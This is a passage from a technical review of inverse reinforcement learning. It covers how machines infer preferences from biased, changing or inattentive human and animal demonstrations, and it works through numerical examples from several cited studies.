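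In another experiment, 120 people rated explanations for a path like Alice's or Beth's after seeing evidence that the person liked the cafe. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the person gave in to temptation or avoided it. Another 71 people explained the paths without that evidence, in a setting where the person might have false beliefs. They mostly offered other explanations, such as that the person didn't know about the nearer branch or liked the farther one better. The model also ranked false beliefs and plain preferences above temptation, because temptation produces these paths only if the person's tastes fall within a narrow range.

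This agreement shows that the model infers preferences somewhat as human observers do, but not that either is right about the person walking. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority.

### When even the right model is not enough

Even if we know exactly how a person discounts the future, we may still not be able to tell what they want. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and the benefits afterwards 30, with each step of delay discounted as above. Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which beats the 0 from going home. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. A naive person buys the membership and doesn't use it.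 A sophisticated person never buys it, and a resolute one, who sticks to the original plan, buys it and exercises.

Now compare a second naive person, who likes owning a membership and mildly enjoys exercise but suffers badly afterwards.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | 2 |
| Reward for the after-effects | 30 | −6 |
| Value of buying, at the start | 1 | 1 |
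| Value of exercising, once at the gym | −1 | −1 |
| Undiscounted total for buying and exercising | 13 | −3 |

Since going home is always worth 0, the two people behave identically at every level of β. But a machine that weighs present and future rewards equally should encourage the first to exercise and leave the second alone. Skalse and Abate prove that when the machine plans with a different discount for the next step than the person uses, this kind of ambiguity arises in nearly every environment, even with unlimited demonstrations. Their theorems cover behaviour in one environment at a time, so a different choice can still help tell the two people apart. If the gym asked for a binding commitment in advance, exercising would be worth 2 to the first person and −1 to the second, and they would tend to choose differently.

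### Can a machine tell errors from preferences at all?

Evans and colleagues decided in advance which errors people might make. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that a machine could not work out both the errors and the preferences from behaviour alone, even if it knew what the person would do in every situation.

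A person can be modelled as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The machine sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it. If someone always takes the detour around the laptop, at least four pairs of reward function and planner fit that behaviour perfectly.

| Planner | Reward | What the machine should do |
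|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option | Keep coffee away from the laptop | Take the detour |
| Picks the worst option | Bring coffee near the laptop | Take the short path |
| Takes the detour whatever the reward | None | Anything |
| Picks the best next movement | One point for each movement the person in fact makes | Copy the person |

Every possible reward fits the person's behaviour, because any reward can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces that behaviour anyway. The machine therefore cannot rule out a reward under which its own behaviour is very bad. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the machine does, its loss under some reward is at least half of the largest loss possible.

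Occam's razor, which favours the simplest pair, does not solve this problem. Simplicity here means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any pair that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The last two pairs in the table come very close to that minimum, since a program can build each of them from a record of the behaviour in a few extra lines. The reward in the fourth pair resembles the one that Rawat and Rust build from choice frequencies.

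Simplicity also doesn't distinguish the first two pairs. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only a few lines of code, so describing the person as competently protecting the laptop is about as simple as describing them as incompetently trying to soak it.

The final step is that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the empty ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and one person may change their mind. This step is a conjecture supported by examples, and the measure of simplicity depends on choosing a reasonable programming language. But the argument doesn't need the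 sensible account to be much more complex, because simplicity could not pick it out even if it were only as simple as its mirror image.

### Adding assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so they must share assumptions beyond favoring simple explanations. A machine needs some of these assumptions too. Evans and colleagues supply one when they treat the undiscounted value of a meal as what the person really wants. If they had instead counted the person's preference at the restaurant door, Alice would have got exactly what she wanted, and no record of her walks could show which assumption is right.

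*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that the model of the person can be improved either by researchers adding detail by hand or by the machine learning the model from data. One example of the first approach is a 2020 method by Gong and Zhang that, according to *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), infers both people's reward and their false beliefs about how the world works. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* makes the looser assumption that people have true preferences, but that their answers may not reflect them when a bias is likely.

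Changing the person's situation can sometimes replace an assumption about their errors. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies someone who learns by trial and error which option works best, while an observer sees the choices but not the results. If the person mistakes a quarter of failures for successes, an option that works 60 per cent of the time seems to them to work 70 per cent of the time. Their choices then match those of an unbiased person whose option does work 70 per cent of the time, however long the observer watches.

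Confirmation bias, by contrast, grows with the person's confidence. If the observer makes a favoured option fail many times in a row, an unbiased person gives it up, while someone with a strong enough confirmation bias explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can distinguish the two with a limited number of forced failures if the person starts out confident enough. The test can fail for a bias that doesn't depend on belief. Someone who overlooks some successes but recognizes every failure would respond to forced failures like an unbiased person.

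### When biased behaviour reveals more

A bias can even help the machine infer preferences, if the machine knows about the bias. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a driver who wants to merge into another lane and may care a little or a lot about speed. A driver who plans well ahead merges between the same two cars in either case, so the machine can't tell from the manoeuvre how much the driver cares about speed. A short-sighted driver leaves the road to overtake if they care a lot about speed and merges normally if they care less, so the machine can infer the preference.

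When the driver planned three steps ahead and the machine modelled this correctly, one merge removed about half of the machine's uncertainty about which of four possible rewards was the true one. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, one merge removed less than 1 per cent of it.

Chan and colleagues found similar results in 20 small random worlds. They created eight kinds of imperfect planner by altering the equation that a perfect planner uses to value its options. Some were optimistic, some overestimated their control over events, and some discounted hyperbolically. Seven of the eight revealed more about their reward than a perfect planner did, for at least one strength of the imperfection. One of the seven was the ordinary noisily rational planner, so the benefit does not require systematic bias. Behaviour is informative when it changes with the reward, and a perfect planner often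 does the same thing for many rewards.

The benefit depends on a correct model of the person's errors. When the simulated people were biased but the machine assumed they were noisily rational, it could do worse than if it had kept its initial guess. It often did better when it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness worked better than ignoring short-sightedness altogether.

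All these people were simulated, so the researchers knew both the bias and the true reward. Finding the right type of bias in a real person is harder. Chan and colleagues note that when Shah and colleagues tried to learn biases from data in 2019, it helped very little. Shah and colleagues blamed the limits of their neural network planner.

### How much harm does a slightly wrong model do?

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that it can in tasks with continuous actions, such as moving an arm by any distance. For any model and any set of demonstrations, they construct a hypothetical person who is as close to the model as one likes and for whom those demonstrations are the most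 likely ones, but the squared error in the inferred reward weights is more than half of the largest possible.

The construction relies on very narrow spikes, where the true person is strongly drawn to the precise actions in the demonstrations but otherwise behaves almost exactly as the model predicts. If someone inexplicably liked passing the laptop at exactly 12.37 centimetres, the machine would infer a reward to explain that distance, and the reward might be completely wrong. The spikes are so narrow that they barely change the average difference between person and model. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely to exist.

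They also prove a more hopeful result:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between person and model

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Hong and colleagues average it over the situations the person meets. The bound on the squared error is linear in this divergence, so halving the divergence halves the bound.

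The result depends on two conditions. First, only one reward can best fit the demonstrations under the true model of the person. Second, for both the person and the model, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards everywhere as the reward's weights change, by at least an amount c. Roughly, an action that becomes less likely as a weight rises must not become more likely again as it rises further. Hong and colleagues show that some simple navigation tasks violate the second condition.

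In the example of the overestimated detour, the bound is quite close to the actual error. If w can lie anywhere between about 0.1 and 2.4, c is 0.16 and the divergence is 0.024, so the error in w can be at most about 0.55. With plenty of data, the actual error is 0.5. The bound is loosest for people who almost always make the same choice. If w could be high enough for the person to take the detour 95 per cent of the time, c would be below 0.05 and the bound would rise to about 1.

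For specific biases, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence grows at most in proportion to the size of the person's false belief about how the world works, or to the error in the assumed discount factor. They checked this in simulated grids and in Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. Ten people also played the game and tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. The error in the inferred reward fell as the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards how these people played. This was a fairly easy test because the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad, and the model of human play combined all ten people.

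Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they conclude that very mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the reward. The two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues get their bound only by adding conditions. A designer who relies on that bound should first check that the conditions hold for the task.

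### Keeping every reward that fits

A machine can also avoid modelling the errors in detail and assume only a limit on how costly they are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, published in May 2026, does this for several imperfect demonstrators. Each has a declared limit ε on how far their behaviour falls short of the best possible. The machine keeps every reward r that satisfies

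(best total achievable under r) − (total the demonstrator earned under r) ≤ ε

for all the demonstrators at once. These rewards make up the feasible reward set.

The same calculation works for separate sets of demonstrations from one person. Suppose the detour has a penalty of 1 and the person's average loss is at most 0.3 per trip. In set A, the person takes the detour on 8 trips in 10. If w is too large, the two short paths are large mistakes, and if w is too small, the eight detours are, so w must be between 0.63 and 2.5. Set B, with 6 detours in 10, allows 0.5 to 1.75, so both sets together allow 0.63 to 1.75. Adding a set either narrows the range or leaves it unchanged.

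This method requires no assumption about whether an error is random or systematic, or about its direction. The person who overestimates the cost of the detour loses about 0.4 per trip on average. With a limit of 0.41 and many demonstrations, the machine keeps every w from about 0.4 to 2.4, which just includes the true value of 2.39. Standard maximum-entropy IRL would estimate w at 1.89.

The method also does well when different demonstrators get different things right. In one test, 20 simulated demonstrators crossed a grid with 20 shortcuts, and each knew only one of them. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall of the best route under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum-entropy IRL, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because most demonstrators missed each shortcut and the method learned from the majority. The feasible set also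 did better in a test where a language model learned to use arithmetic tools from five demonstrators who each knew one tool. For one person, this suggests collecting sets of demonstrations under conditions that lead to different mistakes. If the person makes the same mistake every time, further sets repeat the same constraint and the range doesn't narrow.

However, the method does not select a single reward. In the example, the range from 0.4 to 2.4 includes values on both sides of 2, so it does not determine which route to take in the new room. The set can also include useless rewards, such as one that scores all behaviour equally. The paper's remedy is to pick the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a much worse baseline, such as random behaviour, but this adds no evidence about what the person wants.

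Someone also has to supply the limit ε, and if it is too low, the machine may discard the true reward. With ε = 0.2, set A alone would exclude every w above 2, including 2.39. The paper suggests starting with a generous limit and tightening it while checking the machine's performance, but that requires an independent way to recognize good performance. The method also assumes that all the sets share one true reward. With ε = 0.2 and the sets with nine detours and one detour, it keeps only values between 0.78 and 1.22, close to the false indifference that pooling produced.

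The limit on errors is the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say a machine cannot do without. The demonstrations alone could not rule out a person who secretly wanted coffee on the laptop and always took the detour, but a strict enough ε does, because that person would be failing badly by their own standards.

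## What if the person's goal or skill changed between demonstrations?

Most methods for inferring rewards assume that the person wanted the same thing in every demonstration. That assumption fails for a driver who drives safely to the store one day and hurries to a meeting the next, an example from *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011). If the driver labelled each trip with its purpose, a machine could learn a separate reward for each purpose. People rarely supply such labels, so the machine has to guess them.

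### Guessing labels and refitting rewards

An intention is the reward function that a person is pursuing at a given time. In a model with several intentions, every demonstration has a hidden label that gives its intention. The machine needs the labels to learn the rewards, and needs the rewards to guess the labels. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues use expectation-maximisation (EM), which starts from random rewards and alternates between two steps:

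1. The machine calculates the probability that each demonstration came from each intention. This is proportional to the intention's current share of all demonstrations, multiplied by the probability of the demonstration under that intention's reward.
2. The machine updates the shares and refits each intention's reward by IRL, counting each demonstration in proportion to its probability of belonging to that intention.

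Suppose the person takes the detour 90 per cent of the time with intention 1 and 10 per cent of the time with intention 2, and the two intentions are equally likely beforehand. One detour then favours intention 1 by 9 to 1. If the machine knows that ten demonstrations share one intention, it can multiply the ratios from each. With nine detours and one short path, the detours favour intention 1 by 9⁹ to 1 and the short path favours intention 2 by 9 to 1, so the whole set favours intention 1 by 9⁸, or about 43 million, to 1.

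Knowing which demonstrations belong together also helps the machine learn the rewards. For the two days with nine detours and one detour, the machine might start from a vague guess that the two intentions have detour rates of 60 and 40 per cent. If it labels all 20 demonstrations separately, it assigns intention 1 six-tenths of every detour and four-tenths of every short path. There are ten of each, so intention 1 gets the equivalent of 6 detours and 4 short paths, and its refitted rate is 60 per cent again. EM would also stay at 90 and 10 per cent, or at 50 and 50, if it started there, because separate labels ignore the fact that most of the detours came on the same day.

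If the machine gives each day a single label, Monday favours intention 1 by 1.5⁸, or about 26 to 1. The refitted detour rate for intention 1 is 87 per cent after one round and 90 per cent after two. The inferred values of w are then 3.20 and −1.20, the same as when each set was fitted separately, and the false indifference that pooling produced disappears.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues could sort unlabelled demonstrations by intention because a full trajectory contains many choices. If each of 50 movements is 1.1 times as probable under one intention as under another, the whole trajectory is about 117 times as probable. Sorting fails when different intentions lead to the same behaviour. With no laptop on the table, for example, a careful person and a hurried one both take the short path. *Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Intention, Unlabeled, and Overlapping Demonstrations*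 reports that earlier methods cannot recover the rewards when intentions share demonstrations in this way, and proposes another way to cluster the demonstrations.

Demonstrations in separate clusters can still share a goal. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for "behavioral modes", which can differ in strategy as well as in goal. Someone who passes the laptop on the left one day and on the right the next might produce two clusters while having the same goal.

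A machine that has sorted past demonstrations correctly still has to work out which intention applies today. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues average the rewards, weighting each by its probability given a new demonstration. On Wednesday, before the machine has seen a new demonstration, the average of 3.20 and −1.20 is 1.00, which gives the same false indifference as before. After the machine sees one detour, the average is 2.76, enough to justify a detour with a penalty of 2.

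### Gradual changes and sudden switches

A person's goal can also change during a demonstration, for instance if they stop worrying about spills once the cup is past the laptop. Researchers have mostly studied such changes in mice. Their standard test is a set of recordings of ten thirsty mice moving freely for seven hours in a dark maze with 127 locations and a water port at one dead end.

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (2022), model the change as gradual. In their method, DIRL, the reward for being at location s at time t is

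r_t(s) = α₁(t) × u₁(s) + α₂(t) × u₂(s) + …

Each u is a goal map, which gives every location a fixed reward, and each α is the weight on that map at time t. The model assumes that a weight changes by a small random amount at each step, so it favours slow drifts over sudden jumps. For the thirsty mice, Ashwood and colleagues found one map that rewarded the water port and another that rewarded the entrance, or home. Home became more rewarding than water about six seconds into a trajectory. On trajectories left out of training, DIRL's predictions were much better than those of methods with a fixed reward.

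DIRL's weights follow the same course in every trajectory, so Ashwood and colleagues first selected 200 similar trajectories. This also removed roughly the first 25 trajectories of each mouse, when it was still learning the maze. They say DIRL needs more than a hundred trajectories, which is far more than most people would give in a session with a robot.

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) models sudden switches instead. Its method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), assumes that at each step the animal either keeps its current intention or switches to another, with probabilities that depend only on the current intention. HIQL estimates these probabilities and the rewards using expectation-maximization (EM).

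Applied to whole coffee demonstrations, this model would explain an isolated odd choice as noise. Suppose the chance of a switch between demonstrations is 5 per cent, and one short path appears in a long run of detours. Switching to intention 2 and back is 361 times less probable than never switching, but the short path is only 9 times more probable under intention 2. Two short paths in a row are 81 times more probable, which is still not enough. Three are 729 times more probable, so a switch becomes the better explanation.

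In the maze, Zhu and colleagues found two intentions, which they called "thirsty" and "tired". HIQL predicted the mice's behavior better than DIRL did, and Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that goals switch suddenly. But the two methods also fit rewards differently. In a simulated grid, HIQL did better than DIRL even when each had only one fixed reward, so the way it models change may not explain all of its advantage in the maze. Adding intentions improved HIQL's predictions in the maze much more than DIRL's, which is better evidence for sudden switches.

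A second experiment is closer to the problem of separate sessions. Nine mice chose between two water spouts over 64 sessions. Only one spout gave water at a time, and the water switched to the other spout once a mouse was choosing correctly often enough. Zhu and colleagues fitted their model to each mouse separately and settled on three intentions. The mice chose correctly 86 per cent of the time in "exploitation", 64 per cent in "disengaged" and 56 per cent in "exploration". The mice were thirsty and presumably wanted water throughout, so the three intentions look more like ways of choosing than different goals. A disengaged mouse resembles a tired person whose β has fallen.

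### Switches that depend on what has just happened

A fixed chance of switching goals poorly describes someone who becomes careful after spilling coffee. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SWIRL, a method in which the chance of a switch depends on where an animal is and the reward depends on where it has just been.

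The maze suits this model because the port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk had good reason to leave. SWIRL fitted best with three intentions: seeking water, going home and exploring. For an exploring mouse already at the port, leaving had an inferred reward of 1.0 and staying only 0.4. SWIRL predicted held-out trajectories better than versions without these two kinds of history, and the intentions it inferred did not switch rapidly back and forth as theirs did.

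The result did not carry over to recordings of mice wandering in an empty arena, where letting the reward depend on previous behaviour made predictions worse. Ke and colleagues suspect the cause was their data preparation, which merged repeated movements and so discarded information about how much time had passed.

SWIRL has to list every combination of recent locations, and two steps of history in the maze already produce 127², or 16,129, combinations. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, replace this list with a small recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of the trajectory. Their method, PRISM, repeats three steps:

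1. For each moment i and intention k, calculate the probability that k was active. This is proportional to fₖ(i) × πₖ(aᵢ | sᵢ), where fₖ(i) is the network's current weight on intention k, and πₖ(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability of the observed action under that intention's reward.
2. Train the network to reproduce these probabilities, with an optional penalty on changes from one moment to the next.
3. Refit each intention's reward, counting every moment in proportion to its probability of belonging to that intention.

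Sheng and colleagues first tested PRISM on a simulated agent that becomes frustrated. The agent tries to cross a small grid, and each time it meets a barrier, its chance of giving up and heading back rises by 15 percentage points, up to 90 per cent. PRISM predicted held-out trajectories best, and HIQL was a close second.

The evidence that PRISM recovered the agent's goals better is weaker. Sheng and colleagues compared how much the agent would gain from the true and the learned behaviour. PRISM's error was 2.40 for reaching the goal and 5.60 for giving up, against 2.51 and 6.12 for HIQL. A method with a single reward had a lower error than PRISM for reaching the goal, at 2.06, but a higher one for giving up, at 6.74. This contradicts their report that PRISM had the lowest error for both.

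In the mouse maze, PRISM found the same three intentions as SWIRL. Its held-out log-likelihood was −0.65, against −0.73 for SWIRL (closer to zero is better). If these are natural logarithms averaged over steps, PRISM gave the mouse's actual move a typical probability of 52 per cent, and SWIRL 48 per cent.

The third test used BridgeData V2, a large collection of recordings of people steering a robot arm by remote control. Sheng and colleagues grouped the camera images into 2,048 states and the movements into 32 actions. With four intentions, PRISM divided the recordings into approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it, and idling. These divisions are sensible, but they are stages of a single task, and a person who reaches for a cup and then grasps it has the same goal throughout.

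None of the tests of DIRL, HIQL, SWIRL or PRISM compares separate sessions from the same person. The spout experiment comes closest, with about seven sessions per mouse, but Zhu and colleagues used it to find switches from one choice to the next and did not examine whether a mouse's rewards differed between days.

### Can enough intentions explain any noise?

A model that could assign a different intention to every demonstration could explain all of them perfectly and reveal nothing about the person. For the coffee routes, two intentions are enough if one always produces the detour, the other always produces the short path, and the machine chooses between them after seeing the route.

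One safeguard is to penalize a model for its complexity. The Bayesian information criterion, which Zhu and colleagues used, adds a penalty of ln n for each adjustable number, where n is the number of observations. With 20 coffee demonstrations, the penalty for a second weight is 3.0. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 14.7 for the days with nine detours and one, which justifies the second weight, but only 0.97 for the days with eight detours and six, which doesn't. The criterion doesn't always single out one model. For the mice at the spouts, it supported either two or three intentions, and Zhu and colleagues chose three because they made more biological sense.

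Another safeguard is to test the model on demonstrations it was not trained on. But scores on those demonstrations can keep improving past a sensible number of intentions, as PRISM's log-likelihoods show.

| Number of intentions | Mouse maze | Robot recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

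Sheng and colleagues say the maze scores level off from four intentions, although the scores keep rising slowly. They chose three intentions for the maze and four for the robot because they could name the resulting intentions. With five or more, the robot's extra intentions captured brief gripper adjustments.

PRISM's way of assigning intentions may explain part of this steady rise. In the maze, its network uses the mouse's current move to assign an intention to that moment. If the held-out score uses those assignments, the model is predicting a move it was already given. The mouse has four possible actions, so four intentions, each always producing a different action, could then get a perfect score. The penalty on switching intentions makes this less likely in the maze, but Sheng and colleagues set the penalty to zero for the robot recordings. The comparison with SWIRL would also favour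 PRISM if SWIRL had to predict each move without being given it.

A stricter test would infer the person's current intention only from what they have already done. Suppose the coffee drinker takes the detour on their first trip on Wednesday. The model with two intentions gives an 82 per cent probability that they will take it again, while a model that pools the days gives 50 per cent. The 82 per cent prediction will be about right if the person has careful days and hurried days, but the pooled model will predict better if they are indifferent and choose at random on every trip.

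### Finding the fewest changes

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, make the number of reward changes the main criterion rather than only a penalty. They look for the sequence of rewards that explains the behaviour with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the last moment, extends each period for as long as one constant reward fits all of it, and then starts a new one. They prove that this gives the smallest possible number of changes, because each period reaches as far back as it can.

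Suppose the person takes 8, 7, 9, 2 and 1 detours out of 10 on five successive days, and a constant reward counts as fitting a period if the likelihood-ratio test does not reject it. Working backwards, the machine groups days 4 and 5, finds that day 3 does not fit with them, and then groups days 1 to 3. A single change between days 3 and 4 is therefore enough to explain the data, with w at 2.39 before it and −0.73 after.

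The basic algorithm needs the exact probability of every action at every moment, because it would otherwise count any random difference as a change. Shehab and colleagues therefore also give versions that allow for estimation error.

Whether a method should look for the fewest changes depends on how the person changes. Someone who moves to a bigger desk may change their habits once. Someone who hurries every other day changes nine times in ten days, even though two intentions are enough to describe them. HIQL handles the second case better because it can return to an earlier intention.

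### A person who is still learning

Sometimes the person's goal stays the same but their behaviour changes because they are learning. The people who taught a robot to press buttons, for example, taught it much better on their second day. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) models this learning with a simulated demonstrator that starts with no information about how good each action is and updates its estimates after every attempt. For each candidate reward, the machine calculates what the demonstrator would have learned so far and how probable that makes the next demonstration.

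Suppose the person takes the short path, splashes the keyboard, and takes the detour on the next trip. A machine that assumes fixed behaviour counts one trip of each kind and infers indifference, while one that models learning can infer from the change that the person minded the splash.

A beginner can even reveal more about their preferences than an expert. In one of Giles and Chan's examples, a person chooses between two actions, one of which usually gives an apple and the other a banana. If the fruit is instead random, an expert knows the choice makes no difference, so their choices don't show which fruit they like. A beginner tends to repeat an action that gave them a fruit they like and abandon one that did not. The machine can infer their taste from this if it sees which fruit they got.

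Giles and Chan also tested a machine with the wrong model of the learner. In a simulated grid with 25 possible rewards, the machine initially gave the true one a probability of 4 per cent. When it treated a learner as having fixed behaviour, that probability had barely risen after 181 demonstrations. A rough model of learning worked much better. For one type of learner, the probability reached at least 20 per cent across a wide range of wrong assumptions about how that learner updated its estimates.

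The machine that assumed fixed behaviour did worst on the earliest demonstrations, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them. In the grid, learners were more informative than experts when choices were noisy (β = 2), but less informative when choices were reliable (β = 10). All these demonstrators were simulated, and real people may learn in ways that none of the models describe.

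Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, infer the reward from the way behaviour changes. If a learner becomes more likely to repeat what it has just done, the result was probably rewarding. One trajectory is too little to estimate the learner's current behaviour, so they bundle neighbouring trajectories and treat them as coming from a single policy. They prove a limit on the average squared error of the estimated policy:

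error ≤ 4γ(B − 1)ε / (1 − γ) + 4L / (BT) + 2ε²(B − 1)²

B is the number of trajectories in a bundle, T is the number of steps in each, and ε is the most that behaviour can change from one trajectory to the next. γ is the discount factor, and L grows slowly with the number of policies the machine considers. A larger bundle reduces the middle term, which comes from having too little data, but increases the other two, which come from mixing old behaviour with new.

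Suppose γ is 0.9, L is 10, T is 100 and ε is 0.001. The limit is then 0.40 for single trajectories, 0.21 for bundles of three and 0.36 for bundles of ten. If behaviour changes ten times as fast, bundling only makes the limit worse. Likewise, pooling a person's demonstration sessions helps only if the person changes slowly compared with the noise in each session.

The method also assumes that the learner improves in small steps of a known size, in the direction that most increases its reward. Some reinforcement learning algorithms improve this way, but a person who suddenly finds an easier way to move the robot's arm does not.

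### Separating lasting preferences from the task

A person who behaves differently on two days may have the same underlying preferences and a different job to do. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the reward into two parts:

reward in a task = θ* + R

θ* is what the person cares about in every task, such as being courteous to other drivers. R is specific to the task, such as getting into a parking space, and the machine knows it in advance.

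This can reconcile the day with nine detours and the day with one. If the machine is told that being late on Tuesday raised the penalty for the detour from 1 to 5.4, it infers w = 3.20 from both sets without assuming a second intention. But it has to get that information from a source such as a calendar or the person.

Amin and colleagues show that identifying θ* takes more than one task, and that a well-chosen series is enough. Suppose w lies between 0 and 8. The machine first sets up a room where the detour costs 4. If the person takes it, w must be at least 4, and the detour in the next room should cost 6. Each demonstration halves the remaining range, so ten narrow it to less than 0.01.

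The search is that fast only if the person always chooses the better route. Someone with w = 2.39 and β = 1 would take the short path about 40 per cent of the time when the detour costs 2, and the search would then permanently rule out the true value. Repeating each task several times would make such mistakes rarer but would require more demonstrations.

Amin and colleagues also consider the more usual case, in which the machine cannot choose its tasks. The machine proposes how to do each task as it comes up, and the person gives a demonstration only when the proposal is clearly worse than what the person would have done. They prove that the number of such mistakes grows at most in proportion to d² log(d/ε), however the tasks are chosen, where d is the number of unknown weights and ε is the loss the person will tolerate. The guarantee holds only while θ* stays the same. Each correction permanently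 excludes some weights, so if the person's lasting preferences change, the machine may already have excluded the weights that match the new preferences.

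## Does variation show indifference or lack of attention?

A person's demonstrations can vary even when their goal and skill stay the same, because the person is attending to something else. Suppose someone guides a robot arm carrying a cup past a laptop ten times, and the cup passes the laptop at distances from 5 to 50 centimetres. They may not care how close it gets, or they may care a great deal but have been too busy keeping the cup level to watch the distance. The robot should ignore the laptop in the first case and keep well clear of it in the second, but the recordings may look the same.

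### Why machines take variation for indifference

Merker and colleagues point out that standard IRL treats inconsistent behaviour as evidence that the person gives a feature little weight. In maximum-entropy IRL this happens indirectly, because the method uses only averages. If the person ignores the laptop while moving the cup, the rest of the task determines how close the cup passes to it. The average closeness is then about what the model predicts for a weight of zero, so the inferred weight is near zero. Variation alone does not bring the weight near zero. If the distances vary widely but are mostly larger than they would be if the person ignored the laptop, the method still infers that the person wants to avoid it.

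Other methods use the variation directly. *Learning Context-Adaptive Task Constraints for Robotic Manipulation* (2020) uses the variance in the demonstrations to calculate a weight for each part of a task, which determines how strictly the robot should follow that part. The larger the variance, the smaller the weight. When people showed a two-armed robot how to turn an object, the position of each hand varied a lot at the start, but the position of the hands relative to each other varied little throughout, so the robot gave the relative position a large weight for the whole movement. *Shades of Success* (November 2026) also uses consistency across demonstrations, in this case to decide which variables matter when grading a robot's performance.

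Research on human movement gives this practice some support. *Analytical-stochastic model of motor difficulty for three-dimensional manipulation tasks* describes work by Todorov and colleagues in which people let variability build up in aspects of a movement that do not affect the task. But in *Spatio-temporal analysis reveals active control of both task-relevant and task-irrelevant variables*, Rácz and Valero-Cuevas (2013) found that people holding an object still with three fingers also actively control aspects that do not matter to the task. A large variance is therefore weak evidence that someone is leaving a feature uncontrolled. Even if they are, they may not be indifferent to it. The theory explains how people pursue goals they have in mind, and someone concentrating on the cup may have forgotten the laptop.

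### A separate β for each feature

The basic noisily rational model has a single β, which makes the person equally reliable about everything. Merker and colleagues give each feature i its own βᵢ, which measures how consistently the person attends to it:

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + …)

Lowering a single β shared by all features makes behaviour more random without changing the features' relative importance. Lowering the βᵢ for one feature makes the person behave as if that feature mattered less relative to the others, which can change the route they usually take.

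Suppose the person in the two-route example attends fully to the length of the detour, which lowers their utility by 1, but their attention to the laptop varies.

| Person | w | β for the laptop | Share of detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares and attends | 2.39 | 1 | 80 per cent |
| Cares but does not attend | 2.39 | 0 | 27 per cent |
| Attends but does not care | 0 | 1 | 27 per cent |
| Cares and half attends | 2.39 | 0.5 | 55 per cent |
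| Cares half as much and attends | 1.20 | 1 | 55 per cent |

As with a single β, behavior depends only on the product of β and w, which is zero if either is zero. Someone who does not attend to the laptop therefore behaves exactly like someone who does not care about it, and the inattentive person's demonstrations contain no information about w. More demonstrations of the same kind cannot show which explanation is right.

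The last two rows show that partial attention causes the same confusion. But in that case the demonstrations at least reveal the direction of the preference, because β cannot be negative.

### Finding the neglected features and asking about them

Merker and colleagues propose a method called Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), in which the robot looks for features the person may have neglected and asks for new demonstrations that concentrate on them. It has six steps:

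1. **Filter the features.** A language model, GPT-5.2 in the experiments, judges whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary for the task. It should discard the distance to an apple on the table but keep the distance to the laptop.
2. **Measure the variation.** For each remaining feature, the robot calculates the variance of its totals across the initial demonstrations.
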